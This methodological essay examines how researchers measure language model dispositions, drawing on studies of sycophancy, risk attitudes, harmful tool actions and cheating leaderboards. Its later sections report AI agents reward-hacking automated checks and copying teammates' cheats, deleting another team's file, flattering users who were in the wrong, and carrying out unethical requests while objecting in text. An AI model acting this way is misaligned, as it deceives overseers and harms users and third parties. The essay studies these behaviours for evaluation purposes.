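The neutral condition, a bare question, is one of five situations, so answers to it shouldn't be treated as the model's real opinion and the other four as distortions of it. Similarly, a psychologist who interviewed people only at breakfast would be measuring their anxiety in that situation. Only answers in other contexts make it possible to separate the effect of the bare question from the model's general leaning.

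In the neutral condition, the models' written reasoning was formal, used nearly the same vocabulary as for news articles, and had more hedging words such as "perhaps" than in any other context. In the country experiment, every model's choices also shifted toward the northern end of its range in this condition, so an audit like Kerche's, which uses only bare questions, probably overstates how much a model favors the North in other kinds of writing. In the utilities experiment, an outcome's rank differed by an average of 2.7 places between the neutral condition and another context, compared with 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for each of the other three.

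The neutral condition is sometimes typical. In the free-writing experiment, its ranking of the nine models agreed with those from the other contexts about as well as any did, with an average correlation of .65. A researcher has to try other contexts to find out whether a bare question is typical.

In both choice experiments, every prompt told the model never to call the options equal or refuse to choose. Because this instruction was the same throughout, even testing five contexts can't show how much the preferences depend on it. Khan's result with GPT-4o suggests that preferences about lives in different countries may depend on it a great deal.

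## Models compared across personas, risky decisions and user histories

Unlike a writing task, a persona prompt tells the model how to behave in general, for example as an assistant guided by the principles of Taoism. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) used such prompts to test whether models have dispositions that persist when the prompt changes. It crossed five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored each of the 25 combinations for kindness.

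The combinations judge one another. Two of them answer the same question, typically one from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and a third picks the answer that better fits a list of criteria such as compassion and goodwill. The judge doesn't know who wrote the answers, and the writers don't know the criteria. From these choices Chang and colleagues estimate $T_{ij}$, how much judge *i* favors combination *j*, and then find scores *t* that satisfy

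$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}$$

A combination therefore scores highly if high-scoring judges favor it. The 25 scores add up to 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic persona has the highest.

Chang and colleagues attribute 79% of the variance in these scores to the persona and 21% to the model. They take the 21% as a sign that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts. In slides for a 2026 conference, they say this more firmly: "Even when prompted differently, models show consistent dispositions."

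### Where the interaction went

The two shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the interaction between model and persona. The paper's appendix gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}[E(T \mid m)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid m)]$$

Here *T* is a score and *m* a model. The first term, the 21%, is the variance of the five models' averages. The second, the 79%, is the variance of each model's five scores around that model's own average, averaged over the models. Chang and colleagues attribute the second term to the persona, but its calculation never uses a persona's average. It combines the persona effect, the interaction and the residual, as the within-person share did in the study of Reddit users. If Chang and colleagues had used the same method but grouped the scores by persona, they would have attributed the interaction to the model.

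How far the models' dispositions persist depends on how the 79% divides. Two invented divisions show the range of possibilities:

| | Model | Persona | Interaction and residual | Expected correlation between two personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly persona | 21% | 63% | 16% | .46 |
| Mostly interaction | 21% | 15% | 64% | .06 |

The last column gives the expected correlation between the models' scores under one persona and their scores under another. In the first row, the personas shift all the models in much the same way, so the kinder models tend to stay kinder. In the second row, knowing which model is kindest as a utilitarian barely helps predict which is kindest as a Taoist. Chang and colleagues would report 79% and 21% in both cases.

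The 21% is also close to what chance would produce. Differences between five model averages have 4 of the 24 degrees of freedom in a table of 25 scores, so models would account for 17% on average even if all the scores were random numbers. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the percentage. The models may still have lasting dispositions, since 21% would be good evidence of them if the interaction and residual were small. Chang and colleagues could settle much of the question without a new experiment by subtracting both the model and the persona averages from the 25 scores.

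Changing the scale might also remove part of any interaction. If the empathetic persona doubled every model's score, the higher-scoring models would gain more points, which counts as an interaction. But elsewhere in the paper, Chang and colleagues convert scores to chess-style Elo ratings, which depend on the logarithm of the score. On that scale, every model would gain the same 120 points.

The persona share depends on which personas the researchers chose, just as the situation share in the anxiety questionnaires depends on the choice of situations. Chang and colleagues wanted only positive personas that people might really use, and they ran this test for only one set of values, universal kindness.

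Another experiment in the paper is better evidence that differences between models persist. Chang and colleagues rated the same five models, without personas, on questions from three sources: AskReddit, a set of moral dilemmas about AI, and requests that volunteers wrote for a chatbot.

| Elo rating for kindness | AskReddit | Chatbot requests | AI dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1568 | 1543 |
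| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1460 | 1538 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1478 | 1403 | 1433 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1559 | 1493 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1448 | 1468 |

Models account for 71% of the sum of squares in these 15 ratings, the interaction and residual together for 29%, and the source of the questions for less than 1%. The source figure has to be small because each rating compares a model with the others on the same source, so the ratings would not change if the dilemmas made every model kinder. As variance components, models account for about 57% and the interaction and residual for 43%. Ratings from two sources should therefore correlate about .57, though this estimate is rough with only five models. Gemini ranked first on all three sources, while Grok 4 rose from fourth on AskReddit to a close second on the chatbot requests.

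### The same order in three tasks

All three sources of questions in that experiment asked for written answers, which other models rated. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared decisions in three very different tasks. In the first, a model steers a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind. In the second, it watches a simulated patient's vital signs and assigns one of five levels of urgency. In the third, it divides money among three investments, one much more volatile than the others. Six models completed 100 trials of each task, and 100 people did the same tasks for comparison.

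Two models may act differently because one sees more danger or because one is more willing to accept it. To separate these, Sun and colleagues had the models rate the risk in each trial from 0 to 100, sorted the decisions into five categories from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5), and fitted a curve for how a model's decisions change with its own risk ratings. A model's risk attitude is the average height of its curve,

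$$\text{attitude} = \int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

where *x* is the rated risk divided by 100 and *E*(*x*) is the expected decision at that level. A model with a higher value acts more boldly at the same rated risk. The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

| | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
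| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most cautious in triage and investment and the most aggressive with the drone. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 1.00 between triage and investment. Between the drone task and either of the others it was .33 and not significant. The triage ranking correctly predicts which model was bolder for all 15 pairs in the investment task and for 10 of the 15 in the drone task, where all five wrong predictions involve Grok 4.

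Sun and colleagues also report perfect agreement across the three tasks (a coefficient of concordance of 1.00, p = .017), but only with Grok left out. With all six models, the coefficient is .62 and the same test gives a p-value of about .10. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the agreement among the other five, although dropping the one model that doesn't fit after seeing the results can easily produce a false pattern. The probability that three random orderings of five models are identical is 1 in 14,400, or at most 1 in 2,400 after allowing for six choices of which model to drop. But leaving Grok out makes the result look more general than it is. Someone who has tested a new model in only one task can't know whether it will behave like the five or like Grok.

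Grok was also inconsistent within tasks. In triage, when it rated the risk about the same, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for the other models. But noise doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Grok made its most common decision 97% of the time in the investment task and still ranked as the most cautious model. Qwen3 Max also kept its place in the order, even though its risk ratings for the same drone environment varied more than twice as much as Grok's.

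The drone task may be part of the reason. Its measure of caution compares how often a model moves up or down with how often it moves right, toward the goal, while the wind is blowing. But the wind pushes the drone left or right, so moving up or down doesn't correct for it. A model may make such moves mainly to get around walls, in which case the measure partly reflects how it finds a route. The models also rated the risk in this task only after each trial, when they could see how many times they had crashed. Still, the measure put five models in the same order as the other two tasks did, which would be unlikely if it reflected only route-finding.

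A response bias could produce that order even if the models were equally willing to take risks. Suppose two models always make the same investments in the same markets, but one rates every market 20 points riskier than the other does. The model with the higher ratings then invests as much in a market it rates 70 as the other does in a market it rates 50. Because the analysis compares the models at equal ratings, the model with the higher ratings appears bolder, although the two never act differently. If it also gave higher ratings to patients and drones, it would look bold in all three tasks. Comparing the models' decisions in identical environments, without the ratings, would test this.

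Despite these problems, Sun's experiment is the strongest evidence among these studies that a difference between models can carry over to a very different situation. The tasks share no subject matter, each result draws on 100 trials, and five models rank in the same order on them. This evidence covers only relative caution, because the models' order on risk sensitivity, meaning how steeply their decisions change as rated risk rises, was not stable across tasks. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, which were apparently small by human standards, since people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive while the models fell in a narrow band. Sun and colleagues attribute the narrow band to training on human feedback but didn't test models without it. Some of the human spread may also be noise, because each person had at most 15 minutes per task.

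### When the same context has opposite effects

Most requests reach a model in the middle of a conversation, or after it has stored information about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a history makes models more sycophantic. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly in the opinion of other Reddit users. Each request ended in some version of "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted an answer as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

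Each model answered without context and with each of three kinds of context. The first was a string of unrelated conversations from a public dataset, matched in length to the students' histories but containing nothing about the user. The second was a student's own conversations. The third was a short memory profile of the student's personality, with an instruction to take it into account. The table gives the rate of agreement sycophancy without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind. Changes in parentheses were not statistically significant.

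| | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

Unrelated conversations made three models more sycophantic and GPT 5.1 less so. This is a crossover interaction, in which the effect of a situation changes direction from one model to another. If the conversations had raised the rate by 15 points in Llama and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini and had lowered it in no model, there would still have been an interaction, but it would be true to say that they increase sycophancy. Because GPT 5.1 became less sycophantic, no single direction describes the effect on every model. The average change over the five models is +4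 points, which is fairly accurate for GPT 4.1 Mini, understates the effect on Llama and has the wrong sign for GPT 5.1. Like the reversals in the worked table, this one cannot be removed by changing the scale.

Gemini and GPT 5.1 even trade places. Gemini goes from 30 to 39% and GPT 5.1 from 41 to 32%. For these two models alone, the average rate is about 36% with or without the unrelated conversations, and each model's average over the two conditions is within a point of that. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that neither the model nor the context matters. The interaction accounts for 95% of the sum of squares. (Llama and GPT 5.1 also respond in opposite directions, but Llama is the more sycophantic of the two in both conditions.)

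The reversal is unlikely to be sampling noise, as the standard error of GPT 5.1's change was only 0.9 points. Llama's figure is less secure, because more than half of the unrelated conversations made it produce gibberish. Jain and colleagues excluded these, leaving 17 of the 38 conversations. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. Random classification mistakes would make the changes look smaller but would not reverse them. A more important limitation is that the analysis treats the ten requests for advice as fixed. The standard errors reflect variation between conversation histories, so they don't show whether GPT 5.1 would also become less sycophantic on ten other requests.

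Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the large effects of memory profiles may come partly from the instruction to personalize. Commercial systems may also build and use memories differently. GPT 4.1 Mini had written the chatbot's side of all the students' conversations, so the other four models were continuing from its answers rather than their own.

Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, the extent to which a model's explanations of political topics reflect the user's own views. They tested only Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, and a student's conversations had no significant effect on either model. But the better a model could infer a student's politics from the conversations, the more closely its explanations matched the student's views. The effect of context on perspective sycophancy therefore depends on what the model can infer about the user, whereas agreement sycophancy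 increased in three models even when the context contained no information about the user.

Jain and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may depend on the interaction with the user rather than being a fixed property of the model. Their results support this only in part, because some models are clearly more sycophantic than others on average. Adding the changes in the table to the rates without context gives approximate rates for all five models in all four conditions. Models account for about 63% of the sum of squares in these rates, contexts for 12%, and the interaction between model and context, together with the residual, for 25%, about twice the share for context alone. The changes for the students' conversations and memory profiles strictly apply to students who were neither men nor liberal, but the adjustments for other students were not significant.

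The interaction is large enough to mislead someone who chooses a model by its answers to questions without context. Gemini is the least sycophantic of the five models without context, but with a memory profile its sycophancy rate is about 75%, the second highest. GPT 5.1 has the lowest rate with a memory profile, about 44%.

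## What a claim about a model's disposition can assert

Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of five models when given no context and the second most sycophantic when given a memory profile of the user. Calling it sycophantic could mean that it often agrees with users over some set of prompts, that it does so more than other models, that it does so when it has information about the user, or that it always does so, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

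Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, proposes that researchers decide what kind of claim they want to make before they choose a test, and then limit the claim to the conditions they tested. The table applies this to claims about an imaginary model A.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An average over stated prompts | A agreed with the user in 30% of answers to these ten requests | Several runs of each prompt |
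| A comparison between models | A agrees with users less often than B does | Both models on the same prompts, and an interaction small enough for the order to hold on other prompts |
| A conditional profile | A agrees more often when it has a profile of the user | Repeated runs in each condition, and other models if the claim is that A is unusual |
| A claim about every situation | A never agrees with a user who is in the wrong | More than any sample of prompts can provide |

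An average is the most modest of these claims. It requires no comparison with other models and no variance components. If A agreed with the user in 30 of 100 runs, its rate in those runs was 30%. But people usually want to apply the figure to untested prompts. The possible error then depends on how much A's rate varies from prompt to prompt, which a researcher can estimate from A's answers alone.

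A comparison between models depends on the interaction, because the interaction can change the models' order on the next set of prompts. Lin adds that the test may also need measurement invariance, which means that a given score means the same thing for each model. The personality questionnaires lacked this invariance when one model's high score came from a trait and another's came from a tendency to choose high numbers.

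A conditional profile describes how a model's behavior varies between prompts, so averaging over prompts would remove its content. If every model agrees more when it has a profile of the user, the statement in the table is true of A but doesn't distinguish it from the others. To show that A reacts unusually strongly, a researcher has to measure the interaction, which counts as error in a ranking. The interaction also has to repeat in new observations, as the profiles of the children at the summer camp did.

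Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, provide an example. They altered benchmark questions in ways that left the right answer unchanged, such as adding typos, padding the prompt with special characters, or paraphrasing. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging padding lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 21.6 points and that of GPT-5 by only 0.8. The most damaging paraphrase cost Llama nothing and GPT-5 5.7 points. GPT-5 is the sturdier of the two on average, but someone who knew only that would expect it to cope better with paraphrases as well. (Each model answered each version only once, so some of these differences are noise, though probably not the 21.6 points.)

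A variance share cannot support a claim about every situation, because it only summarizes the spread of scores in a sample, and a single exception can refute such a claim. The exception may add almost nothing to the variance, or it may occur in a situation outside the sample. Even if models accounted for 100% of the variance, this would mean only that the prompts in the study made no difference to the scores.

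### Strong dispositions with no variance between models

Models can have strong dispositions even when the model share is low. Suppose nine models each cheat in 95% of runs, whatever the context. The model, context and interaction components are all zero, yet every model has a very strong tendency to cheat. If a tenth model that never cheats joins the study, the model share becomes 100%, although the other nine behave as before.

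Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a tendency that may be nearly this general. In 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents using six frontier models worked in teams on tasks with an automated check that they could pass by cheating. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate's submission was available. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. If the six models contributed equally to that figure, each model must have cheated at least 64% of the time, because the average could not otherwise reach 94% even if the other five always cheated. Differences between models would then be small in this condition because nearly all the agents copied the cheat.

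A high model share can likewise go with trivial differences, as it did for agreeableness in the free-writing experiment by Trhlik and colleagues.

If a study includes only one model, there is no model share to report. That model's average is also the grand mean, so its model effect is zero by definition, and there are no degrees of freedom from which to estimate a model component. This limit applies to the main calculation by Romanou's group, which treats each model separately. They divide the variation between right and wrong answers into a part due to the question and a part due to the wording, and find that wording can account for up to half. They call this an upper bound because, with single runs, the wording component also contains random variation. Researchers can learn a good deal from this result about how sensitive one model is to wording, but they need to compare its figure with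 those of other models to tell whether it is unusually sensitive.

### Reliability when the shares are 40, 40 and 20%

For a comparison or an average, the variance components show how far the result should carry over to other prompts. The split that Trhlik and colleagues found on average, 40% for models, 40% for contexts and 20% for the interaction, can serve as an illustration. Reading the percentages as sums of squares for nine models in five contexts gives the following components:

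| | Share of sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 8 | 5.000 | 0.875 |
| Context | 40 | 4 | 10.000 | 1.042 |
| Interaction and residual | 20 | 32 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The model component, for example, is (5 − 0.625)/5 = 0.875. For an average over *n* contexts, the generalizability coefficient and the dependability index are then

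$$E\rho^2 = \frac{0.875}{0.875 + 0.625/n} \qquad \Phi = \frac{0.875}{0.875 + (1.042 + 0.625)/n}$$

| | One context | Mean of five contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Dependability index | 0.34 | 0.72 |

A ranking of these models from a single writing task would be a mediocre guide to their ranking in general, while a ranking from all five would be a good one. Statements about a model's actual level are harder to support, because they would need 18 contexts to reach 0.90, while a ranking would need seven.

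These figures are illustrative, because the 40, 40 and 20% are averages over 11 traits that differ a great deal. For agreeableness, the same calculation gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.61 for one context and 0.89 for five. For fear, it gives 0.14 and 0.44, even though the interaction's share is also 20%. The difference comes from the model effect, which accounts for only 9% of the variation in fear. A modest interaction share therefore does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

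The calculation also treats the five writing tasks as a random sample of contexts, and it applies to averages over 500 texts, not to single essays.

### How many prompts, models and runs

Two studies from 2026 use generalizability theory to work out how many measurements a researcher needs when language models act as judges. In both, the object of measurement is a piece of text or the system that wrote it. The judge, the wording of its instructions and the repeated run are conditions of measurement, like the situations in a study of anxiety.

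Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark for whether a model's answers are safe. Each model judged each response eight times under each of five wordings of the instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the overall safety score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wordings. The wording itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

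Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and all eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A fourth judge might have helped more than the repetitions, but the study had only three, which also makes it a weak basis for estimating how much judges differ in general.

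Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses an example from language teaching in which models rate how appropriate learners' written requests are. Kishore simulated the data with chosen variances and then showed how a researcher would recover them, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

| Wordings × judges × runs | Ratings per response | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability index |
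|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Four ratings spread over two judges and two wordings are more useful than five runs with the same judge and wording, because the repeated runs also repeat that judge's peculiar opinions. Those runs agreed closely, with a typical coefficient of .93, so a researcher who had checked nothing else would have thought the ratings excellent.

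Both studies favor varying the judges and the wording over repeating the same test, but the best number of judges, wordings and questions depends on the task. When Messing analyzed MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the error and all effects involving the wording accounted for 2.7%. The money was therefore best spent on more questions. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of error.

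The 2.7% also depended on which prompts were included. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until they were cut off. Counting these answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share from 2.7% to 70%. Leaving the wording out seems reasonable, since cut-off answers don't show what a model knows. But someone who wants to know how a model performs with prompts that ordinary users write, including careless ones, might have good reason to keep it. Researchers therefore have to define the universe of generalization, here the range of prompts the claim is meant to cover, before they calculate the percentage.

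Repeated runs matter more when two systems perform similarly. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten reasoning strategies, which are procedures for getting a model to work through a problem, 30 times each with the same model. On a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored the second best in only 77% of head-to-head runs. A researcher who ran each of the two once would have had nearly a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win.

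None of these designs protects against a bias that all the judges share. Kishore built one into the simulated data by making the models, but not the human raters, reward long answers. This bias raised the generalizability coefficient because the judges all preferred longer answers. The models' average ratings also correlated .88 with the human ratings, so the usual check against human opinion did not reveal the bias either. Kishore found it only by testing whether the gap between model and human ratings grew with answer length.

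### An interaction that depends on the scale

A claim that one model is more sensitive to a prompt than another can be true on one scale and false on another. Suppose two models take harmful actions at different rates, and a change of prompt multiplies the odds of harm by 11 in both. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

| | Original prompt | Changed prompt | Increase | Odds multiplied by |
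|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 10% | 9 points | 11 |
| Model B | 10% | 55% | 45 points | 11 |

The prompt raises model A's odds from 1/99 to 11/99 (a probability of 1% to 10%) and model B's from 1/9 to 11/9 (10% to 55%). In percentage points, it affects B five times as much as A. Partitioning the four rates gives 41% of the sum of squares to the model, 41% to the prompt and 18% to the interaction. If the researcher partitions the log odds instead, the prompt adds 2.4 for both models, and the shares are 50%, 50% and 0%.

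If a study reports rates and finds an interaction of 18%, it may be only because one model started closer to zero. Rohrer and Arslan call this kind of interaction removable. A reversal, such as the one between GPT 5.1 and Llama in the sycophancy study, would remain if the rates were converted to log-odds.

The better scale depends on the question. A company that expects a million requests should use percentage points, because the changed prompt would cause 90,000 additional harmful actions with A and 450,000 with B. A researcher who wants to know whether the two models respond to the prompt in the same way may prefer log-odds, since a model with a rate of 1% has little room to show a decrease in percentage points. A claim about sensitivity should therefore name its scale.

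### Harmful actions in Lumen-bench

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) report a prompt effect of almost this size in *Lumen-bench*. They gave 30 models access to 21 ordinary office tools, such as one that filters job candidates, and asked them to do 108 things that are clearly wrong. One request was to exclude candidates who had been to a public school or lived in poor neighborhoods. Each request was tested in five languages, with five kinds of social pressure and with none, and under two system prompts, for a total of 194,400 trials. The "ethical" prompt told the model to evaluate each request carefully and refuse if it seemed unethical, illegal or harmful. The "neutral" prompt left this instruction out.

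Models took the harmful action in 2.76% of trials with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral prompt. Bonás and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of harm, and estimated that the neutral prompt multiplies the odds of harm by 11.47 (95% confidence interval 6.54 to 20.10).

The regression's odds ratio of 11.47 is much larger than the fivefold rise in the overall rate, and about twice the odds ratio of 5.6 calculated from the two overall rates. Most of the gap between 11.47 and 5.6 probably comes from averaging over very different models. In the two-model example, the odds ratio is 11 for each model, but the average rates of 5.5% and 32.5% give an odds ratio of 8.3. The regression compares each model with itself, so this averaging doesn't shrink its odds ratio.

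However, the regression has a single prompt term for all the models and no term for an interaction between model and prompt. It therefore assumes, without testing, that the odds ratio is the same for every model. The estimated ratio of 11.47 is a context effect, and applying it to a particular model would be a conditional claim that the regression cannot support.

Even if the assumption is correct, the prompt changes the rate of harmful action by far more percentage points for some models than for others. Across all conditions, the models' rates ranged from zero to 46%. With a common odds ratio of 11.47, a model with an overall rate of 46% would go from roughly 19% with the ethical prompt to 73% with the neutral one. A model with an overall rate of 0.5% would go from about 0.1% to 0.9%.

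The results for language show how badly a common term can describe one model. The regression estimates that asking in Hindi instead of English multiplies the odds of harm by 2.7. For Llama 3.1 8B with the ethical prompt, the rate rose from 1.23% in English to 40.22% in Hindi, which multiplies the odds by about 54. But with the same prompt, 12 of the 30 models had equal rates in the two languages, mostly because both were zero, and four had a lower rate in Hindi. "Models are less safe in Hindi" is a fair summary of the average, a large understatement for Llama, and of no use in predicting those 16 models. (Bonás and colleagues had a language model translate the requests from Portuguese and did not have bilingual people check them systematically, so part of the effect may come from the translations.)

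### Models with no harmful outcomes

Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, took no harmful action in any of their 6,480 trials. Bonás and colleagues had to leave them out of the regression, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero. The neutral prompt may not affect these models, or it may multiply a rate of one in a million by 100. Both possibilities are consistent with the data, so the 11.47 describes only the other 27 models.

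The three models did not act on an unethical request in any of the 6,480 trials, but this doesn't show that they never would. A common rule of thumb is that if something does not happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. These trials are not independent, because they are 60 versions each of the same 108 requests, and a model that refuses to forge a medical record in English will probably refuse in Spanish too. If we count each request only once, the limit is about 3/108, or 2.8%, rather than the 0.05% that 6,480 independent trials would give. So one in 40 new requests of the same kind could lead to a harmful action in at least one version, and the study could still have missed it. More runs of the same requests would not lower this limit, and the limit doesn't apply to other kinds of request.

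A rate of zero also doesn't show why a model did nothing. To check whether the models could use the tools, Bonás and colleagues gave each model 110 trials with legitimate requests, such as paying an authorized invoice. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110, GPT-5.4 completed 87 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. So there is good evidence that Gemini is disposed to refuse harmful requests while carrying out similar legitimate ones. Claude's zero may be partly due to a reluctance or inability to use the tools.

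A disposition claim has to specify the behavior as well as the situation. In 8.6% of cases where a model made a substantial tool call, the judge (OpenAI's o4-mini) found that the model objected or refused in its text but carried out the harmful action anyway. The claim "this model refuses unethical requests" could be true of such a model's text even though the model still carries out the requests.

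### What a leaderboard average asserts

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a ranking of 20 models by how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines a model's score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

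| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

(The figures for Claude and Grok are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.)

The 8.0% figure is straightforward as an average over the stated scenarios, but very different models could have the same average. One might cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario. Another might cheat every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Knowing the scenario would let someone predict exactly whether the second model would cheat, but wouldn't help with the first. Similarly, a model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the rest.

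The average also predicts results in new scenarios better if the model cheats at the same rate in every scenario. Another 25 scenarios should then give about 8% again. If the model instead always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, the standard error from the choice of scenarios is about 5.5 points, so a new set could plausibly give anywhere from 0% to nearly 20%. It would then be unwise to conclude from rates of 4.1% and 8.0% that Claude Fable 5.2 is generally more honest than Gemini 4 Neon.

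The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much more reliable. For a score of 62.8%, the largest possible standard error from the choice of scenarios is about 10 points, which would occur if, in each scenario, the model either always cheated or never did. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is 62 points. Even in this worst case, the two models would almost certainly rank in the same order on another 25 scenarios of the same kind.

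Messing found a similar contrast on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks models on tasks done through a computer's command line. The published confidence intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also counted variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

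There is still a good case for averages. Someone who gives an agent thousands of varied tasks needs to know how often it will cheat overall, and an average measures this regardless of which tasks the cheating comes from. Averages are also easier to measure than profiles, because measuring the rate in each of 25 scenarios takes many more runs than measuring the overall rate with the same precision. In people, too, general levels are more repeatable than profiles. Averaging can also improve accuracy as well as reliability. When Messing had models predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

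Averaging over test conditions also makes a ranking harder to manipulate. A developer can enter many versions of a model in a ranking and publish only the best result. Messing estimates that with 27 versions, luck alone would add 56 Elo points if one judge with one set of instructions did the scoring, but only 32 if the ranking averaged over three judges and five wordings.

The case against averages is strongest when the model will face different tasks from those in the test. A company that wants an agent only to manage shared storage would learn more from the scenario with the deleted file than from the average of all 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge which universe of tasks the scores represent.

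The scores don't show how models behave when the stakes are higher. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher", which may be true. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But that research concerns the effects of training, not whether models that cheat more in Gray Swan's scenarios also cheat more when the stakes are high. To show that, a researcher would have to test the same models in both kinds of situation and see whether they rank in the same order. If the interaction between model and stakes is large, the leaderboard could be accurate and still predict behavior poorly in the cases that matter most.

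Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute cannot settle the matter. They measured how often models cheated when searching a computer system for hidden text under rules that banned certain shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Here Anthropic's model cheated less than the three OpenAI models, whereas an OpenAI model has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's ranking. But these are not the models in the table above, so the change in order could come from the models, the tasks or the definition of cheating. The three OpenAI rates are also too close to rank with 475 runs each.

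Gray Swan's scores also apply to the conditions in which the agents worked. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when working alone but mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and many copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". Among agents later given a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A model with a low score on its own could therefore cheat often in a team, and someone who plans to use it in one would need its rate in teams. Publishing a model's rate for each scenario or condition alongside its average would serve both kinds of user and would not require revealing the test items.
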